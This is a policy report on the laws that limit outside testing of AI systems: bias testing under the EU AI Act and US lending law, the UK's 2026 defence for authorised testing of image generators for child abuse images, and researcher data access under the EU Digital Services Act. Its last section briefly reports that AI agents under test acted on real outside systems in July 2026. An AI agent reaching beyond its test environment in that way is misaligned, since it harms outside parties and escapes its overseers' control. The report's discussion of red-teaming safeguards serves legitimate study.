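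The conditions may still be too heavy for many of the organisations that the extension was meant to help. An employer that misjudges strict necessity breaches Article 9 of the GDPR and risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to test for bias, so an employer that never tests does not breach it. If an employer does test and finds a gap, Article 4a does not prevent a rejected applicant from using the result in court. A vendor with a legal department can manage these risks, but a small employer has several reasons not to test its tool.

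The rule also does not supply the sensitive data needed for testing. An employer that has never recorded its applicants' ethnic origin still has to ask them or estimate it, and applicants may decline to answer.

### Auditors and academics outside the company

Article 4a covers providers and deployers and does not mention auditors or researchers. An auditor hired by a provider might handle the data as the provider's "processor", the GDPR's term for someone who acts only on another organisation's instructions. The GDPR does not treat a processor as a third party, but Article 4a prohibits access by "other parties" and does not make clear whether that includes contractors. A recital in the 2024 Act allows providers to use outside firms for certified checks of their data, which suggests that some access is permitted.

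A cautious vendor could avoid the question by having its own staff run the auditor's code and hand over only the table of counts. The auditor would then have to trust the vendor not to leave out unfavorable files.

An academic with no contract might argue that a university using a commercial hiring tool in a study is itself a deployer. The AI Act's definition is broad enough to make this plausible, but Article 4a permits processing for "bias detection and correction", and the academic cannot correct somebody else's tool. The academic also still needs the files, and an employer that assembled them under Article 4a may not pass them on.

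Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that builds its own CV ranker for an experiment is therefore exempt from the Act's duties, but it presumably cannot use Article 4a either, and the GDPR still applies to its data.

Academics can instead rely on the GDPR's exception for scientific research, which depends on EU or national legislation and so varies between countries. German federal law, for example, allows researchers to process special-category data without consent if the research requires it and their interest substantially outweighs that of the people concerned. This could cover a university's analysis of job applicants' files, but it does not oblige the employer to share them, and the employer needs its own legal basis to do so.

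Researchers can also ask applicants directly. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data that an organisation holds about them, so rejected applicants could request their files and donate them, with a statement of their ethnic origin and explicit consent. However, the people who volunteer may not be representative. Suppose half of the 50 wrongly rejected minority applicants in the example donate their files, but only a tenth of the other 150 do. The researcher would receive 40 files, 25 of them showing an error, and would measure an error rate of 62.5% when the true rate is 25%. Donated files can show that a tool made particular mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how often it makes them.

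Public equality bodies have better access to companies' documents than academics do. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, an authority that enforces non-discrimination law can ask the market regulator for documents that the authority needs for its work and that the Act requires companies to keep. If necessary, the regulator must get them from the provider or deployer. For a high-risk hiring tool, these documents should eventually include the vendor's account of how it looked for bias.

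Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a wider rule. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows processing of data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. The rule applies beyond AI, and a university could rely on it to examine another organisation's decisions. A tester may not use the data to make decisions about the people it describes, may not cause them substantial damage or distress, and must stop processing a person's data if that person asks in writing. These limits address much of the European authorities' concern about abuse without restricting the rule to developers and users of AI.

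### Self-testing in American lending law

American lenders face a similar problem with labels. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or national origin, although mortgage lenders must collect some of this information. A lender may ask for this information to conduct a "self-test" if it tells applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer.

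In 1996 Congress made the results of lenders' self-tests privileged, a protection that Article 4a does not offer. If the lender meets the conditions, neither a government agency nor a rejected applicant can obtain the results for use in a discrimination case. Congress wanted lenders to look for discrimination without fear of producing evidence against themselves.

The privilege covers a test that a lender designs and uses specifically to check its compliance with the Act, and that produces information not available from its loan files or other records. For example, a lender might send people of different races to its branches to pose as customers. The lender loses the privilege if it publishes the results, relies on them as a defence, or fails to take appropriate corrective action when the test shows that a violation probably occurred. A lender that invites a university to test its system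 and publish the findings therefore loses the privilege.

A lender that sends pairs of invented applications through its scoring model, changing only the names, would probably qualify for the privilege, because the test creates new information. The privilege does not cover a lender that analyses its existing loan files to compare error rates, as in the example of the 1,000 applicants. It is therefore least useful for tests that find indirect bias, which are the kind that Article 4a makes possible.

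Critics can fairly object that the privilege hides evidence from people a lender has wronged. The lender's duty to take corrective action partly answers this objection, but applicants who never learn of the test can't easily question whether the correction was adequate. The privilege also covers only credit, with a similar provision for housing loans, so it does not help an employer that tests a hiring tool.

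### Colorado's self-testing exclusion and its repeal

Colorado's first AI law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied to employers as well as lenders. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", but excluded from that term any use of a system solely for self-testing to find, reduce or prevent discrimination. A company would therefore not have violated the law by running biased software on test files to check it for discrimination.

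Colorado's exclusion protected the act of testing, but a developer whose own tests showed that a system already in use had caused discrimination, or probably had, would still have had to tell the state's attorney general and every known deployer within 90 days. The lending privilege, by contrast, lets a lender keep its findings private if it corrects the problem.

The exclusion never took effect. Colorado repealed the law before its postponed start date of 30 June 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports, after critics said its obligations would stifle innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

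The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not define algorithmic discrimination and has no exclusion for self-testing. Companies remain liable under the state's existing discrimination laws. Losing the exclusion probably makes little difference to whether a test is legal, because the new act regulates decisions about real people, and scoring invented applicants or old files involves no such decision. The act has a research provision, but it is for people who build systems. It excludes from the definition of developer anyone who develops and uses a system solely for research, without making real decisions with it.

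Colorado's new law reduces companies' incentive to test for bias more than their freedom to do so. The 2024 law would have required deployers to assess each high-risk system for discrimination risks every year, and the new one drops that duty. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that criticised the change, lists the duty of care and the risk-management programmes among the other requirements dropped. From January, an employer that rejects an applicant with a tool's help must explain the tool's role within thirty days, but the new act does not require the employer to compare its rejection rates between groups.

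## Authorised testing of AI models for child abuse images in Britain

A tester who asks an image generator for a sexual image of a child may create illegal material, and good faith alone does not excuse it. In 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to authorise such testers and provide them with a defence. The power came into force on 29 June, but ministers do not appear to have used it, so testers cannot yet rely on the defence.

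### The law before the reform

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make an indecent photograph of a child, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The offence also covers a "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, including realistic pictures made by an AI model. Other laws cover possession and images that do not look like photographs.

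Someone charged with possessing a child abuse image can argue that they had a legitimate reason for having it, but the Protection of Children Act 1978 has no such defence for making one. The Act excuses people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and it has exceptions for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A developer could argue that testing its own safeguards prevents crime, but if prosecuted, it would have to prove this at trial.

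The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained the reform to Parliament, described companies that test for this material as "legally blocked" or facing "significant legal risk". Developers could train a model to refuse, but they could not find out when the refusals failed or check whether a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets websites to remove them, could act on an image only after somebody had made and shared it.

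The government's papers cite no case in which a tester was charged or a company abandoned a test. The US Copyright Office refused AI researchers an exemption partly because they lacked such evidence. The British case is stronger even without it, because a realistic sexual image of a child plainly falls within the 1978 Act.

### What the 2026 Act allows

The government announced the reform on 12 November 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill would already have let ministers arrange tests of image generators built for abuse. The amendment replaced that power with a wider one, which is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

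Before a tester can have a defence, ministers must write regulations, consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on the parts that concern them, and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. A Secretary of State must then authorise the tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary for this role.

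The Act itself answers only some of the questions that fix an exemption's scope.

| Question | Set by the Act | Left to regulations or ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Anyone a Secretary of State authorises | The choice of testers |
| Which systems? | Any technology | Nothing further required |
| Which purposes? | Finding out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or can be used to create it | Nothing further required |
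| Which acts? | Testing, and activities connected with it, that would otherwise be a listed offence | Which listed offences get a defence |
| How much? | No limit | Any caps |
| On what conditions? | None | Handling, storage, deletion, fees and penalties |

The November announcement named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers, and the memorandum added officials in the Home Office or other departments. The Act does not list eligible testers, so a minister could authorise a university. It also has no nationality rule or professional register, unlike the reported plan for accrediting security researchers.

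Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on who may test under them. The earlier version of the power would have required ministers to name outside testers in the regulations. The government argued that testers would change over time and that delays in authorising new ones could leave gaps in testing. It called the choice of testers "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The change is convenient for ministers, but rejected applicants will have no published criteria to cite unless the regulations include some.

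The Act lists the offences for which ministers may create a defence. For England and Wales, the list covers twelve provisions, including those on making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. The list omits two new pornography offences that the same Act creates, one on sex between relatives and one on sexual activity with someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. An authorised tester who produced only that material would have no defence unless ministers added those offences to the list, which they can change by regulation.

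### Handling, deletion and breaches

The Act has no rule on where testers keep the images, who may see them or when they must delete them. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards and consider how to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal content and support the researchers' wellbeing. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the amendment in the House of Lords, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a copy of the official record.

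A rule on deleting the images will be difficult to write. Destroying an image at once prevents leaks, but a developer may need it to confirm that a repair has worked, and a regulator may want proof that the test happened. Ministers could require testers to destroy the image quickly and let them keep a written record of the model version, the result and the date. The record would show how often a model failed, though nobody could later check the tester's judgement about a borderline image.

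The regulations may create a new offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who break their conditions. They could also lose the defence, and would then face the original offence and a possible prison sentence. The Act does not specify which consequence would follow a missed deletion deadline.

Even a full defence would apply only to the listed crimes, which do not include computer misuse, and a company could still close the tester's account.

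### A power without regulations

Sections 111 and 112, which contain the power and the list of offences, have been in force since 29 June 2026, but there seem to be no regulations or authorised testers yet. Developers and charities therefore face the same legal risk as before.

The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool built or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In late August 2026 the official text of the Act still showed this offence as not in force. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet published in May, says the testing defence should let organisations hold such tools to study them. If ministers bring the offence into force before anyone is authorised under the testing defence, a child-protection body that studies these tools will have to rely on the narrower exceptions for crime prevention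 or for people assisting Ofcom.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The government supported its announcement with IWF figures comparing January to October 2024 with the same ten months of 2025.

| What the IWF counted | Jan–Oct 2024 | Jan–Oct 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated material | 199 | 426 | +114% |
| Individual AI images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 | −14% |
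| Images and videos in the most severe category | 2,621 | 3,086 | +18% |
| Images of children aged 0–2 | 5 | 92 | +87 images |

Each report is a webpage, counted once whether it holds one illegal image or hundreds, so the government's headline that reports had more than doubled refers to pages. The number of individual images and videos fell, while the share in the most severe category rose from 41% to 56%. All these figures are evidence that the problem is serious, but not all of them show that it is growing.

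The number of AI-generated videos grew much faster. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which the May factsheet describes as an increase of 26,385% on the previous year. That percentage implies that it found only 13 in 2024. The factsheet also says that in 2025 the IWF confirmed that 311,610 reports of all kinds contained or linked to abuse material, so AI-generated material accounted for well under 1% of them.

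The IWF can count only what it finds and recognises. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some child-safety organisations, including the IWF, have warned that AI images are becoming hard to tell from real ones. The count may therefore miss more AI images as models improve.

The figures also do not show which models produced the images, and the usefulness of authorised testing depends partly on that. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that many come from open-source models whose training data included images of real abuse. Offenders also adapt ordinary models to make such images. A company can make its own service safer by testing it, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded and altered. Child-protection bodies could still learn from examining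 those copies, which is presumably why the Act covers investigating tools as well as testing safeguards.

### The same test in the United States

American federal law also makes it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of real children. The ban also covers computer-made images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and altered pictures of an identifiable child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on images that only appear to show a child, so the law treats some invented images more leniently unless they are obscene. This distinction is little help to testers, because they cannot know in advance which kind of image a model will produce.

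US federal law protects a person who possesses fewer than three child abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This may help someone who comes across an image by accident. It is not a defence to a charge of producing such an image, and a systematic test could easily exceed the limit.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, has argued that this legal risk makes models less safe. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that the law does not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from rigorous tests. She also thought that companies such as xAI could already be doing more. Her Stanford HAI profile dates the article to 12 January, shortly after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced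 sexualised images of people without their consent.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour for responsible testing. According to a Newser summary, she compared the delay with the years before the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security researchers. In January 2026 she was still asking Congress to hold hearings, a much earlier stage than Britain's enabling power has reached. The Justice Department could act sooner by extending its 2022 policy to these testers, though the states would still enforce their own laws on such images.

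The lack of an American exemption also limits the British one. A British authorisation is no defence to an American charge, so a developer based in California would probably have to run the tests in Britain and keep the images there. Its engineers in California could receive a description of the failure but not the image.

### Tests that create no illegal image

Developers can already look for some weaknesses without asking a model for an illegal image. They can search training data for known abuse images, test a filter on written requests with the image generator switched off, or infer weaknesses from how a model handles lawful material. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, advises testers to imitate real misuse as closely as the law allows.

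There is a strong case for relying on such tests where they can answer the question, because nobody has to look at an abuse image, no real child's likeness appears in one, and there are no abuse images to leak. A developer that finds abuse images in its training data should remove them regardless of what further tests might show. When testing for intimate images of adults, a tester can also avoid the offence by using pictures of volunteers who consent to the test, but children cannot give that consent.

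Indirect tests don't show what happens when a safeguard fails, which is what matters most to a developer. Suppose a filter stops 99% of 10,000 forbidden requests. The developer learns that 100 would reach the image generator, but not whether it would produce 100 illegal images or none, since training may have left it unable to make them. The developer therefore cannot tell whether the remaining risk justifies delaying a release, and after a repair can only count again how many requests get through.

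An automated test that generates images is still a direct test. Even if software scores and deletes an image before anyone sees it, the image existed as data, and British law treats data that can be converted into a photograph as a photograph. Testing whether a live image generator refuses to produce such images has a similar problem, because the tester avoids creating an illegal image only if the model refuses.

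Academics with ordinary accounts usually cannot disconnect the image generator from the filter, as developers can. They therefore need the company's cooperation for the safest form of indirect testing, unless they can download the model.

### Whether to require testing

The Act permits testing but does not require it. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a demand for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". Baroness Kidron proposed a related duty in the House of Lords in November 2025. Her first amendment would have required online services, including generative AI services, to assess the likelihood that someone could use them to create child abuse images, and to report the results to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency (Parallel Parliament reproduces the debate).

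She returned with Amendment 209 in March 2026. It would have required providers covered by the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful online content, to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and agree steps to reduce it, according to the UK Parliament's list of amendments to the *Crime and Policing Bill*. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) quotes one supporter as saying that voluntary commitments and later enforcement were "simply not enough". The minister answered that the government would bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act and that the testing defence would let companies find weaknesses. The section the amendment would have changed became law without the duty.

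Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that the minister's first point mattered because the Online Safety Act covers social media and search services, and a standalone chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by making chatbot providers protect users from illegal content. This duty would give companies a reason to test their models, but a company could try to meet it with filters alone and never learn what its model could produce.

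The main argument for compulsory testing is that careless companies will not join a voluntary scheme. But a duty to generate illegal images would bring them into many more offices and expose many more staff to them, including at small firms with little experience of handling such material. A duty to assess the risk would avoid most of this, because companies could begin with indirect tests and send a model to an authorised body when the results were unclear. Parliament could require the assessment now, but it could not fairly require direct testing until ministers had authorised someone to carry it out.

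### Whether academics should qualify

Ministers have spoken mainly of developers and public-safety organisations, and the American proposal, as Tech Policy Press describes it, also concerns technology companies. Academics have a claim to authorisation too, because nothing in the Act requires a developer that tests its own model to publish a failure or tell Ofcom, although ministers could make this a condition. Outside researchers have already contributed to the subject. Pfefferkorn cites a 2023 study of generative models and abuse images by the child-safety charity Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she then worked.

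The case against a general academic exemption is stronger here than for bias testing. Every new laboratory would need secure storage, trained staff and psychological support, and a leak could harm a real child whose likeness appeared in an image. Someone could also pose as a researcher to obtain the images. Checking applicants first therefore seems justified. The Act allows fees to recover costs, which would help pay for the checks, but high fees could exclude universities that would otherwise qualify.

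Ministers could let academics design a study and have an authorised body, such as the IWF, run it. The academics would receive counts of failures by model and type of safeguard, and would not need to hold or see any images. Few academic questions about these models are likely to require more access than this. The academics would depend on the authorised body to classify the results correctly, so a second authorised body might need to check a sample.

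## Vetted researchers under the European Digital Services Act

Even an authorised tester in Britain would have no right to a developer's help. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers data, including internal records of how their algorithms choose what people see. The right to internal records took effect in late October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had reportedly approved no applications. Among AI products, the Act so far covers ChatGPT's search function and the AI features of services such as Google Search.

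### Which companies have to share data

The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. By 31 August 2026 the Commission had designated 28, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. They include social networks, online shops, pornography sites and the search engines Google and Bing. LinkedIn is also designated, so researchers can ask for data on how it recommends jobs. They cannot use the Act to examine an employer's own screening chatbot because it has far too few users.

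Research under Article 40 must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, minors and fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so a study of ethnic bias in job recommendations should qualify. *Data Access for Researchers*, from CELE, an Argentine centre that studies freedom of expression, argues that tying every request to these risks narrows what researchers can study. Most studies of harm will fit the list, but someone who only wants to know how a platform works has to present the project as a study of risk.

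The Commission or the responsible national regulator can require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, while researchers have to infer these from the data.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40 has two routes, which differ in who makes the decision.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | What anyone can see on the service, such as posts, likes and shares | What the company keeps to itself, such as records of which content each user saw |
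| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator, or longer if it gives reasons |

Public data can show what people posted, but not which posts the algorithm showed to whom. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) lists exposure logs and moderation records among the internal data that researchers can now request. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), usually called the delegated act, sets the procedure for accessing internal data. It also lists data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users.

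A researcher with exposure records could check whether LinkedIn showed the same vacancies to men and women with similar careers. Fictitious accounts can only approximate this check because they lack a real user's history.

The delegated act also removes one obstacle to studying real people's records. A platform that receives a formal request under Article 40 has a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing the data because it is legally obliged to do so, unlike an employer that wants to share applicants' files. This extends to sensitive data such as ethnic origin, although the platform may not hold that data, since few people tell LinkedIn their ethnicity.

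### An application to TikTok

Two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for data access on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's online portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's existing tools did not reliably return, and for internal data on shares outside the platform, reported content and the rules moderators follow. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the application and why it failed in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

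Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent regulator that enforces the Act. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. The team applied to the Dutch coordinator, whose assessment was only an opinion. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, made the decision under Irish law because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. Most of the designated companies also have their EU bases there, so the Irish coordinator decides most applications.

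Applicants have to meet seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi report failing five, which implies that they met the other two.

| Condition | What the applicant has to show | The TikTok application |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | A link to a research organisation, for example an employment contract | Failed |
| Independence | No commercial interest in the research, for example by a declaration | Failed |
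| Funding | Who is paying, how much and for how long | Met |
| Security | The ability to keep the data confidential and protect personal data | Failed |
| Necessity | Why the project needs this data for this period | Failed |
| Purpose | Research on systemic risks or on measures to reduce them | Met |
| Publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge without exposing personal data | Failed |

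Some of these failures were avoidable. All three worked full time at universities, but their proof of this was not in an official language of the Irish authority. Their security plan was the kind that had satisfied research funders. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure, which a university should prepare with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. They also regretted applying before the regulators had published much guidance.

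The refusal came on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days after the application.

### What follows an approval

If the team had met all seven conditions, the Irish coordinator would have granted them vetted researcher status for this project and sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand that specifies the data, the deadline and the terms of access. The coordinator sets those terms case by case, according to how sensitive the data are. The company might send the data to the researchers, or keep the data in a secure system where researchers can run analyses but cannot take the records away. Under the delegated act, the company may not restrict which analytical software the researchers use, or make them delete data, unless the request provides for it.

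The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide access. If TikTok replied that it had no data on shares outside the platform, the coordinator would have to examine whether the data did not exist or were inaccessible for a reason such as encryption. Commercial interests may justify stricter terms of access but do not automatically justify a refusal.

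The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. A company that disagrees can ask for mediation, which is voluntary and does not bind the coordinator. The coordinator sets a time limit so that the company cannot use mediation to delay access indefinitely. The company also has a short period to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to a June 2026 briefing by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq. Once access begins, the company has three working days to notify the coordinator. The coordinator can later withdraw access from researchers who break the terms.

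There is a good reason to check researchers before giving them access to data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. Platforms cited this kind of risk when they lobbied against broad access. But in a September 2026 lecture, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

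The risk also varies with the data. A log of the videos each user watched could reveal someone's health or politics, while a moderation manual reveals nothing about any user. The coordinator can allow easier access to the manual, but the applicant must still go through the same procedure.

### The first year of vetted access

By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission said the applications were still being assessed and did not say how many had been refused, although the Irish coordinator had refused the TikTok request three months earlier. In June, Matheson was still waiting for the Irish coordinator's first reasoned request. On 16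 September Weller said that no application for internal data had succeeded.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) gave a different impression in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, writing on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, was "already using" vetted access to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request, which it sent to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. Weller's account is more likely to be right, since she was describing applications generally and her institute advises applicants. If she is right, AlgorithmWatch had waited more than ten months for a decision that should normally take no more than 80 working days.

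Weller listed several reasons for the slow start. Coordinators question applicants over several rounds before they will consider approval. Researchers have to meet formal information-security standards, and anyone comparing three platforms has to file three applications. Applicants also have to ask for data they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. Companies do not have to list everything, and researchers may request unlisted data.

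These figures show that the obligation gave researchers almost nothing in its first ten months. They do not show whether regulators are too strict, because Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that their own application was poor, and few other applicants have published theirs. The Irish coordinator's workload is part of the problem, and so are weak applications.

### Enforcing access to public data

The public-data route is older and has produced more results, mostly after researchers or the Commission took action. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Of this, €40 million was for failing to give researchers access, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026).

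The Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. X rejected applicants who could not prove that they would use the data only for research on systemic risks. The German news site Netzpolitik explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission found this test too narrow. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay, and held that X could not make access depend on payment, a university post or a location in the EU. Eligible researchers may also scrape public pages without the company's approval.

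X submitted a plan to comply, and the Commission accepted a revised version on 15 July 2026. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes three commitments on access: terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape, faster vetting, and free use in "appropriate volumes" of X's API, the interface through which software can request data. The board of national coordinators had called the plan insufficient in June, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. Samuel doubts that the promises will last, and notes that X had not granted direct access to any of the researchers who reported their applications to one public tracker.

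Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that X had to provide this access without quota limits until 30 June. The court confirmed that researchers themselves have a right to the data and can sue in the country where they are based. Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. German courts may refuse an urgent order after a delay of one or two months, so a researcher who waits for a company to reply could lose the chance to get such an order.

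In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable public data. Companies can respond to such findings before the Commission makes a final decision. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, avoided a dispute over this duty by making commitments that the Commission accepted.

### The platforms' own research tools

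Before the Act, researchers depended on tools that companies could withdraw. X ended its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the access X later offered researchers was equal to the API package it sold for $5,000 a month.

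TikTok and Meta offer free research tools with fixed quotas. According to its documentation, TikTok allowed 1,000 requests a day in 2025 with up to 100 records each, or 100,000 records a day. Meta's Content Library, which covers Facebook and Instagram, allowed 500,000 results in any seven days through its API. At those rates, a team collecting two million posts would need 20 days on TikTok and four weeks on Meta.

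Researchers have measured the gaps in the data more closely than the effect of the quotas. Stravato Emes brings together several of their results:

- Research APIs left out about half of the content that users saw in Instagram's Explore feed, and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed.
- Some APIs withheld up to 83% of the contextual information that the platform sends to its own website.
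- Between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks.
- Counts of likes and other engagement could differ significantly from those that users saw, and coverage favoured English-speaking male creators.

The third result makes a low quota more harmful, because some posts will disappear before a team can collect them. TikTok and Meta also require researchers to delete posts that the platforms later remove. Researchers studying whether moderators treat groups differently would lose the posts that matter most, and nobody could repeat the analysis on the same data. A higher quota would speed up collection but would not restore the missing half of the Explore feed.

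Researchers may use the vetted route to request public data if they can show that the existing source is unreliable or in an unsuitable format, which is why the Dutch team included public posts in its request to TikTok. However, the company under study still supplies the evidence. At an expert meeting in Paris, Commission official Victor Alamercery recommended cross-checking internal data against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

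Users can donate their own records as another check, but TikTok's data files often contain only a list of links. When a link expires, the researcher can no longer tell what the user watched.

### Whether the law reaches chatbots and image generators

The Act has no category for AI services, but it covers them when they are part of a designated platform or search engine, or qualify as one. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated. Its search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to OpenAI figures reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The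 EU*.

It is unclear how far the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The Commission could take the same view of ChatGPT's image generator, but it has not done so publicly. No standalone image generator appears to be on the list of designated services, so Midjourney, which suspended Southen, has no duties towards researchers under Article 40. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that other chatbots that search the web could also be designated if they reach 45 million users.

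At least two requests have concerned AI. In February 2024, the day the vetted route was originally due to open, AlgorithmWatch asked for data on chatbots before the European Parliament elections. It then waited 20 months for the delegated act. In October 2025 it requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, because news organisations depend on those visits. Some of the 49 applications counted in May were also about AI features. Researchers cannot yet use the Act to obtain data on ChatGPT.

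From January, vetted researchers could ask OpenAI which sources ChatGPT cites and how it ranks them. Access to public data will probably offer little, because most chatbot conversations are private. Requests for those conversations would face the strictest privacy conditions.

Article 40 entitles researchers to data that the company holds, but it does not oblige OpenAI to raise a rate limit, keep a tester's account open or switch off safeguards so that people can test a model directly. Someone who wants to send ChatGPT 48,048 CV queries would still have to do so as an ordinary customer.

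## Outside evaluators of the most capable models

An ordinary customer cannot switch off ChatGPT's safeguards or test a model before its release. Some developers have agreements that let a few organisations do one or both. These external evaluators get deeper access than any public scheme offers, but the developers mostly decide who they are and what they may examine. In July 2026 AI agents under test acted on real outside systems, and Anthropic stopped external cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks.

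### Testing by agreement

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of this work. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has voluntary agreements with major developers. Under these agreements it tests models before release for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, a non-profit research group, studies what AI agents can do on their own and how well companies control them. Private firms such as the security company Irregular also take part.

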